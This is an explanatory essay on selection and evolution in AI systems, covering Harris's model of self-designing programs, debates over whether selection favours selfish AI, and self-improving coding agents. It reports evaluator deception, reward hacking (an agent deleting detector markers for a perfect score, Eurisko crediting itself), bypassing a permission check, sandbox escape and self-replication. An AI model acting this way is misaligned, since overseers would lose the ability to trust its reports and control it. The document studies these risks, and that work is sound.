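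Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates after changes to the genes that repair DNA. Lenski and colleagues tested three whose rates had risen about a hundredfold, and these three were the fittest at every time point. But *Adapting the engine to the fuel* calls such an increase a high-risk strategy, because harmful mutations accumulate along with useful ones. Another population, in which pieces of DNA often copied themselves into new places, had the lowest fitness of the nine and improved the least. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that these more disruptive mutations left it with fewer ways to improve.

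Even these rankings depend on how researchers measure fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed earlier competition data from the experiment, measuring fitness both per generation and per daily cycle. Both measures showed the same long-term rise, but they ranked the populations differently at almost every time point and differed on which was fittest overall.

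The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to use it as food, which was the most striking new ability to appear. No other population did, though all had the same opportunity every day. Selection can therefore produce small improvements steadily and still be very unreliable at producing any particular new ability.

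The bacteria kept many abilities besides eating glucose, at least early on. *The Origins of Specialization* describes a test of one bacterium from generation 2,000 on a wide range of other substances. The bacterium did better than its ancestor in 171 cases and worse in only 32. Many of these abilities share chemical steps with growth on glucose, so the daily competition protected them indirectly.

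### Harmful steps in Avida

New abilities in bacteria are hard to trace one mutation at a time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used digital organisms instead. In their software, Avida, small programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for computing time. A program received extra time if it could perform any of nine logical operations on numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND ("not both"), and a program had to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

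EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and it never evolved. Selection could build EQU from parts that had been useful for something else, but not in a single leap.

In one population, the researchers traced the ancestry of the first program to perform EQU through 111 steps. Of these, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it. One of the harmful mutations came immediately before the step that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program lost the ability, so EQU depended on the mutation.

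A scheme that requires each new version to do at least as well as the last would have rejected a step that this lineage used to reach its most complex ability, although another route might have existed. A population can tolerate a bad step because only some of its members take it. But evolution had help here, because the researchers chose the rewards and included the intermediate operations. A lineage rewarded only for the final goal might never have reached it.

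### How much faster design could be

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to measure how much a lack of foresight hinders evolution. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), he describes a toy model in which an organism is a program that calculates a single whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is another program, chosen at random, that takes the organism's code and outputs a new version. If the new version calculates a larger number, it replaces the old one.

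The goal is to match the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can produce. Blind search, which starts from nothing each time, takes about 2ᴺ steps. Design, in which something always picks the best mutation, takes about *N*. Cumulative evolution, which tries random mutations but keeps every improvement, takes between *N*² and *N*³. If *N* is 100, design takes about 100 steps, evolution takes between 10,000 and a million, and blind search takes about 10³⁰.

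Evolution does so well because it can solve the problem in about *N* stages. The mutation needed at each stage has a short description, so random choice finds it once in somewhat more than *N* tries, for a total of a little more than *N*² steps. Most of the advantage over blind search therefore comes from keeping earlier gains. When *N* is 100, foresight would cut the number of steps by a further factor of between 100 and 10,000, which is large but much smaller than the improvement over blind search.

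The model makes both methods easier than they would be in reality. Comparing two organisms requires knowing whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can always decide. A single mutation can also rewrite an entire organism, unlike most changes to DNA. The figure for design counts only the steps taken, not the work of discovering which mutation is best, much as Wang's model left out the computation needed to calculate the scores. Real designers have to do that work, so *N* is a lower bound for design in this model, not an estimate of how fast an engineer or an AI would be.

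### Whether design is selection in disguise

The psychologist Donald Campbell would have questioned the comparison. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) argues that every real increase in knowledge comes from trying things without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. Campbell thought this was true even when people use shortcuts, such as looking for a door instead of bumping along the wall until they find one, because eyes are a product of earlier variation and selection, and a shortcut replaces physical trials with ones that take less effort. A chess player, for example, tries moves in thought and discards most of them before touching a piece.

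Selection mathematically resembles reasoning. According to Iacovacci, Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi independently pointed out in 2009 that the equation for pure selection has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A type's share of the population corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence. Iacovacci objects that the two no longer match once mutation is included. This limits how much the resemblance can support Campbell, whose main concern was where new ideas come from.

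Campbell's thesis is plausible as an account of how knowledge begins. If nobody knows anything about which of two options is better, somebody has to try one. But the thesis is hard to test. An engineer who calculates how thick a beam must be may try only one thickness, and a defender can still say that the trial and error happened earlier, in the engineer's education or in the history of physics. Past trials did help to establish the formula, but the engineer does not have to repeat them for every bridge.

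In Fisher's model, this stored knowledge makes large steps much more likely to help. With 100 traits and a distance of 1 from the optimum, a random mutation of size 0.6 helps about once in 740 attempts. If the proposer has a rough theory, so that its steps usually cover 30% of their length in the direction of the optimum and are otherwise random, about half of the steps of that size help. The theory is still mostly wrong about direction, and a test still has to reject the bad half, so this is variation and selection in Campbell's sense.

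In Campbell's view, therefore, design and selection differ in degree. Systems vary in how much information they have before they try something and in how many failures they can tolerate. A bacterial population can survive millions of failures a day, but a laboratory that needs months to train each large model can tolerate very few, so it has a much stronger reason to predict the result first.

### What stays the same as organisms evolve

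Some parts of living things have been extremely stable. Bacteria and people use almost the same genetic code to translate DNA into proteins, although their last common ancestor lived billions of years ago. Nearly any change to the code would alter thousands of proteins at once and kill the organism. Organisms that changed the code almost never left descendants, so it stayed stable without anyone having to decide that it should.

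Abilities that stop affecting reproduction have no such protection. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations often lose their eyes, since mutations that damage eyesight no longer reduce their chances of reproducing. Whole lineages are also unprotected. The great majority of species that ever lived are extinct, and everything alive today descends from the exceptions. A company or government with a single AI lineage could not count on that lineage being one of the exceptions.

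An organism's aims are even less secure. In the Price equation, *z* can stand for the strength of any inherited desire. If animals with less of that desire have more offspring, its average strength falls, however important the desire was to their ancestors. Dogs descend from wolves, but many seek out human company that a wolf would avoid. The change succeeded reproductively, since dogs now vastly outnumber wolves, and the wolves' own preferences played no part in it.

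## Selection among AI systems that design their successors

Dogs have their traits largely because people decided which ones bred. People can shape AI systems in a similar way as long as they decide which ones run. A series of AI systems can have variation, inheritance and selection, so the Price equation applies to them as it does to any population. But much of the biology above also assumes that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, which need not be true when one system designs the next.

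An AI system could write a successor that shares almost nothing with it, and have good reason to expect the successor to be better. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that animals get their genes almost entirely from their parents, while AI developers also borrow ideas from competitors and much older systems, so AI lineages merge. In Boudry and Friederich's view, evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and the most important is whether selection is blind or guided by someone who knows what they want.

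### Harris's tree of programs

Harris's April 2026 model keeps selection but replaces mutation with design. In it, every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, with branches to the successors it might design. The tree is one-way, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. This simplification is reasonable because the number of programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

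Let *yₙ(t)* be the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, *Qₘₙ* the probability that *n* designs *m* as its successor, and *fₙ* the fitness of *n*, which here means the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Each program has only one possible parent, so

*yₘ(t + 1) = Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)*

The parent's code determines *Q*, and people determine *f*. They can decide which programs multiply, but not what those programs propose.

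This much control does not guarantee progress. Suppose each program always designs the same successor, so that the tree is a single line. Fitness along the line can take any values, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Each generation contains only one kind of program, so people have no better program to give the computing power to. Harris concedes that it seems odd for an AI to design something less intelligent than itself, but the model allows it. A laboratory that runs only its newest system, and has that system design the next, would be close to this case.

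With more than one lineage, the winner is not necessarily the one that is fittest now. A program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 will leave three descendants in the next generation and three in the one after. A rival that stays at 2 will leave two and then four. Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If *Zₙ(s)* is the total amount of *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of *n*, the exponent is

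*gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s)* as *s* → ∞

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation. The average is geometric because growth compounds. If the lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, for example, the exponent is 2 rather than 2.5. In some trees the limit does not exist, because fast and slow periods alternate and keep getting longer. For these trees, Harris uses upper and lower versions of the exponent.

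The exponent can stay the same or fall along a line of descent, but it can never rise. If a program *n* has a fitness of 1 and *m* makes up 1% of its offspring, then *n*'s lineage is always at least 1% as large as the lineage that one unit of *m* would produce, with a delay of one generation, because all of *m*'s descendants also descend from *n*. This constant factor doesn't affect long-run growth, since a factor of 0.01 spread over 1,000 generations amounts to 0.995 per generation, and it gets closer to 1 over longer periods. So the exponent of *n* is at least as high as that of *m*. Fitness can still rise along the line, but a program's exponent already includes the fastest long-run growth its descendants will achieve.

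Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors. The first program has a fitness of 1. One of its successors is fitter by 1/2 and the other less fit by 1/2. The next step changes fitness by 1/4, the one after by 1/8, and so on. Fitness therefore never reaches 2, though a lineage that improves at every step approaches it. In this tree, a program's exponent equals the fitness that its best line of descendants approaches.

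| Steps from the first program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The program in the last row is fitter than the first program, but its lineage's share of the population will still fall toward zero, because its descendants can never do better than 1.5. The lineage that begins with a downward step shrinks faster, from half of the population in the first generation to a quarter in the second, 10% in the third and 4% in the fourth. Selection works here because people keep running both branches long enough to see which does better.

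### Keeping locked copies

The weaker of Harris's two conditions for ruling out endless decline, η-preservation, requires that at least a fixed fraction η of every program's offspring be at least as fit as the program itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. Under η-preservation, the population's long-run geometric mean fitness is at least *ηf\**, where *f\** is the best fitness that any lineage can reach or approach.

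That is a lower bound, and the population may never rise above it. In a version of Harris's counterexample with η equal to 1/2, a main line of programs has a fitness of 1, and half of each program's offspring continue the line. The fitness of the other half alternates between 0 and 0.5 from one generation to the next. A program with a fitness of 0.5 passes it on to half of its offspring, and the rest have a fitness of 0. Average fitness ends up alternating forever between 0.4 and 0.625, even though programs with a fitness of 1 are always present, because half of the offspring of every such program are less fit.

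The stronger condition, η-locking, stops this waste. Every program must have a probability of at least η of leaving a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness has an upper limit, Harris proves that the population's average fitness converges on *f\**, and that almost every program's fitness ends up close to it.

Suppose that *f\** is 10 and η is 10%. Locked copies with a fitness above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5 in each generation, and all their offspring stay in that group. Everything else multiplies by at most 9.5, even unlocked programs with a fitness above 9.5. Such a program might have nearly 10 offspring, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the first group, which leaves at most 9. The locked copies above 9.5 must therefore eventually take over. The same argument works for 9.9 or 9.99, so average fitness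 approaches 10.

So a population of self-designing systems can improve stably even if most of its designs are bad, as long as it keeps unchanged copies of the good ones. A laboratory could keep these copies itself by archiving every version and continuing to run some of them. But the theorem does not establish how long convergence takes, and *f\** is only the best fitness that the first program's descendants can reach, which may not be very good. The theorem also requires a locked copy's fitness to stay constant. If people allocate computing power by comparing systems with the newest rival, an old version's fitness will fall even though its code has not changed.

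In the long run, the locked copies, which have stopped designing anything new, also take over almost all the computing power. A shrinking minority of programs may continue to find improvements, but the population as a whole becomes reliable because most of its programs have stopped improving themselves.

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking guarantees much less. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at times, but failures can repeatedly make up almost 1 − η of the population (nearly 90% if η is 10%). This happens if each new program is so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring are useless. Harris does not know whether average fitness could also repeatedly return to low values, and suggests capping each program's fitness.

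### When deceiving the evaluators pays

Fitness in this model is what people reward, which may differ from what is good for them. Harris shows that average usefulness converges when fitness does, provided it varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below. But convergence is not enough if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe, because the harm from even a tiny, shrinking share of such programs could outweigh all the good the others do.

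Selection can favor deception if people judge the systems themselves and some systems are good at misleading them. Harris divides fitness into two additive parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving evaluators. The two vary independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors than an honest one. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both parts converge to their maximum values.

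If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, only a program with the maximum of both reaches 12, while an honest program of the highest ability stays at 10. If the lineages of two such programs start out level, the honest one is behind by about six to one after ten generations. This can happen without any system wanting anything or anyone choosing deception, as long as some systems look better than they are and people cannot tell.

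The result depends on deception having no disadvantage for the system that deceives. If misleading people took resources away from useful work, or if evaluators caught it often enough and withdrew computing power, deception could become a net disadvantage, and selection would remove it. But evaluators can only penalise what they detect, so their penalties select only against deception that is done badly enough to be caught.

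Harris's remedy is to allocate computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. A system then gains nothing by charming or misleading people, because they have no say in the result. Harris acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in an automatic test, as AI agents already do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, gets a high score for the finished task and saves the trick as a reusable skill. An evaluator that checks only whether the task is done will keep selecting for the trick.

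An objective criterion can also do harm without anyone cheating. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Agents earned 100 units for any answer, and those that ran out of money were removed. The model then wrote a replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

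In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, mistakes were free but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent that used 310 tokens per problem went bankrupt in five rounds. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The second market's price was objective, but it left out accuracy, which was the purpose of the arithmetic service.

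The experiment also separated the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting the prompts. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the increase could be chance, but it suggests that the model tends to write more careful prompts even when nothing rewards them. Unlike random mutation, designed variation may tend towards improvement even without selection. In the token market, selection was strong enough to overcome any such tendency.

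Harris's model omits a lot that could matter. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or combine their code. They also cannot change how they design successors in response to other systems or to people's actions. A system that noticed its evaluators becoming suspicious might design a successor that arouses less suspicion, which would make deception harder to remove than the model implies. Combining code could help or hurt, since it would spread safeguards between lineages as easily as harmful techniques.

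### Who controls reproduction

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that selection among AI systems will end badly. It argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It concludes that the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

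In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law undetected would help, and the companies that use it gain on those that don't. People also check the agents' work less as months pass without a mistake, and eventually let AI systems run the development of new ones. At that point the least constrained systems improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended. Millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, giving selection plenty of time to shape them.

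*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems is selfish, whatever its intentions.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this implies they will be selfish. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and by that standard today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and selection, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of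 natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, but then predicts their traits as if the selection were blind.

They also argue that competition between companies does not make selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

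This comparison is less reassuring for Hendrycks's example. People control reproduction in both cases, but passengers have a strong reason to choose safety because they are on the plane and share the risk. The customer of an agent that breaks the law without getting caught lacks that reason, since the customer receives the profit while somebody else bears the harm, perhaps without learning of it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

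They also consider the objection that an intelligent system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this is nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish to have something to hide. In a Darwinian version, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Harris's result describes how this could happen even if people control reproduction throughout. No system has to be selfish at the start, as long as some impress their evaluators more than others. The process does need many generations, and developers have so far trained few generations of large models, though they can try thousands of prompts or agent designs.

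Control of reproduction is central to the warning in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves and selection emerges without anyone directing it. Parasites can evolve in such an ecosystem. They did in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, and parasites of those parasites followed.

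They think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control over it, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved. A farmer who breeds cows for better milk does not make them better at escaping. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who test it, while a general system that becomes more capable may also get better at understanding and influencing them.

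*Evolvable AI* also objects that nobody controls the whole process. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and users, platforms and criminals each select for different things. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders, as with dogs and crops. He is right that such selection is not blind. But for control to provide safety, somebody has to be able to end a lineage that turns out badly, and no single owner of a copy can do that.

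The dispute continued in *PNAS* in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always relied on outward traits until modern genetics. That is true, but some of their crops turned poisonous without warning, though farmers could at least stop planting them.

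Boudry also argues there that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is usually correct for a single conversation. But if developers build the next version from whichever model testers preferred, success at misleading the testers affects which models are kept.

As evidence on how close an ecosystem scenario is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. Readers of Boudry's essay pointed to a case in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These are failures of containment, and Müller and colleagues agree that evolution did not cause the self-copying. To begin evolving in the wild, escaped copies would have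 to survive, vary and leave further copies that inherit the differences.

If that happened, attempts to remove them would favour the copies best at avoiding removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, not a permanent defeat. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. If AI systems instead took deliberate control of their own development, Boudry and Friederich expect them to plan it, so selection would still not be blind. The systems would choose by their own criteria, and the outcome would depend on the goals they had when people lost control.

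Regulators would need to recognise the change before it was complete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that the line between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model's abilities and the whole system around it, including whether it can copy itself and pass on changes.

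## Experiments with programs that improve themselves by trial and selection

People have run small versions of the breeder scenario for more than 40 years. The best-known early one is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. His previous program, AM, explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and stopped finding interesting concepts once it moved beyond those its heuristics suited. Eurisko could change its heuristics and create new ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

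Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller. Lenat won the national tournament with them in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat regularly looked through the program's results and threw out bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

One of the heuristics that Eurisko created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this trick, so Lenat moved a small part of the program to where they could not edit it.

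Useful variations were also hard to get. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that small changes to AM's very short programs often produced meaningful mathematics, but small changes to heuristics, which were longer, usually produced nonsense. Lenat had to invent a notation in which a slightly altered heuristic still made sense.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

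Language models removed much of this difficulty, because they can propose sensible changes to ordinary code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model and tests its rewrites, whereas the original Gödel machine would have to prove them beneficial. The system improves a coding agent by rewriting its scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The model itself never changes. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

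Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent. An agent's chances rise with its test score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test run and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
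4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is the better estimate, because the search selects the program with the highest score, and that score is partly due to luck.

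The improvements were practical. The agent learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best one.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
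| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one poor edit became the basis for everything that followed, and the agent barely improved. Self-editing mattered less. A version whose improver never changed still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, but its progress slowed early while the full system kept improving.

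Only 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, the one ability that the process depends on. The simple model of repeated rewrites assumed only a 1% risk of losing an ability each time. The population survived because the system discarded the failures and returned to older agents. Two steps in the best agent's ancestry lowered the score, much like the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in Avida.

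Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, a better model made most of the improvements to the scaffold unnecessary. That search used OpenAI's o3-mini, and putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent gave 32%, slightly more than the whole search had achieved. Using the evolved scaffold as well added only 1.3 points.

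### A perfect score on the wrong measure

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the agent's code attached special markers to its records of real tool calls. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point for avoiding false reports and a second for actually using its tools.

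One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 after 150 iterations, partly by removing imitated tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two edits by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector found nothing because the model had no markers left to copy, but the model could still make false reports.

The agents could not see the detector's code while editing themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. But hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on markers produced by other code that the agent could change. Eurisko had the same weakness. For an external check to be reliable, the system must be unable to change either the verdict or the evidence it is based on.

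### Other systems that edit themselves

An earlier system applies an improver to itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The improver is a program too, so it can be its own input. If *L* is the language model and *û* scores an improver by the average quality of the programs it improves, then each round is

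*Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)*

With GPT-4, the improver got better on average over the first few rounds at finding a hidden rule in noisy data. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it got worse. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes, such as randomly replacing pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. The experiment also exposed a bug in the scoring code, which gave an accuracy of over 1,000% when some programs returned their answers in an unexpected format.

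*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Gödel Agent rewrites its own code in memory while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent among the systems that can also edit the procedure that makes the edits.

SICA, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The best agent so far, judged half on test results and half on cost and speed, always made the next edit. Over 15 rounds, costing about $7,000 in total, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. In a separate run on difficult mathematics and science questions, the agent improved very little. The model it called for reasoning was already good at such questions, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added scaffold interrupted the model's thinking.

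*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changes how the search chooses parents. AlphaEvolve evolves algorithms instead of agents, including some that help train its own underlying models. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding by making the improver editable as well. All of these systems keep the language model fixed during a run.

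| System | What may change | What else stays fixed | What judges | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The scoring function | Average quality of the improved programs | From 21% to 75% on logic puzzles (3-SAT) not used in the search |
| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including the part that makes edits | The test tasks | Scores on reading, mathematics and science questions | No coding result |
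| SICA | The agent's code | The rule that the best agent makes the next edit | Test results, cost and speed | From 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The search rules | Test results pooled across descendants | From 40% to 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms that people select | The search and the evaluators | Automatic evaluators written by people | A key calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% |
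| Hyperagents | The agent and its improver | The choice of parents and the tests | Scores in each subject | From 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, and from 0 to 71% at predicting which papers a conference accepted |

The figures in the last column are not comparable across systems, because the systems used different models, tasks and starting agents. The zero for paper review, for example, only means that the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

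Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving three systems the same starting agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA reached 50%, though it ran into repeated errors partway through. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The last two differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

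Its method addresses a weakness in the other two. Wang and colleagues measured how well an agent's test score predicted the best score among its descendants, and found that high-scoring agents often had low-scoring descendants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlations on SWE-bench were about 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 24 of 90, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 46 of 90. A's pooled score is 30% and B's is 50%, so the search will usually build on B. The pooled score had a correlation of 0.78 with the later results. Like Harris's lineage exponent, it measures a program by what its descendants achieve.

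Agents that started out stronger gained less. Wang and colleagues began with an agent that already solved 53.2% of all 500 SWE-bench tasks and raised its score to 61.4% with ten times as many evaluations. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. Figures collected in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) show a similar pattern in other systems. Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools as it works, gained 4.8 points on SWE-bench, from 70.6% to 75.4%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points from a much lower start.

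*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a newer system reached 78.3% on the 60 tasks used by Wang and colleagues. That system used a 2026 model, so its score alone does not measure how much self-editing contributed.

### The stationarity dichotomy

Diminishing gains are partly a matter of arithmetic. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, derive what they call the stationarity dichotomy. Suppose that a system's quality starts at *V₀* and can never exceed a ceiling *B*, and that round *t* raises it by *ηₜ* on average. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available at the start:

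*η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀*

The gains must therefore shrink toward zero. If quality starts at 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.6, at most 40 rounds can add 0.01 or more. If every round instead adds at least some fixed amount, however small, quality will eventually pass any ceiling.

The ceiling depends on which changes the system can reach. "Stationary" means that this set of changes stays the same, as when an agent keeps revising its answers with the same model and tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a new scaffold could enlarge the set even though the model is frozen. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs each test in isolation, and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then find and confirm repairs that it couldn't check before. After such a change, progress that had almost stopped could jump, then slow again near the new ceiling.

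They also assume that the model limits how capable the system can become, whatever the scaffold. If so, freezing the model means that improvement will eventually stop, but it doesn't determine when, or how sudden the improvement will be before then. They conclude that safety audits should track changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

The mathematics is sound, but its implications are limited. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so gains on any benchmark scored this way must eventually vanish, even if the system's ability keeps growing. Shrinking gains also don't prove that a ceiling exists. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that escaping a ceiling requires gains that stay above a fixed minimum, but this is stricter than necessary. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their total eventually exceeds any number. The formula that best fitted Lenski's bacteria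 also has shrinking gains but no upper limit.

The evidence fits the first half of the dichotomy but does not establish its cause. Two Claude models made four attempts at each of 55 software problems. With successive attempts, the average gain in the best score fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But scores could not improve on problems already solved, and the remaining problems were harder, which could also explain the decline.

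The amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next in 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming and in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. People normally make large changes first and polish later, which would produce this pattern even without a fixed set of reachable changes.

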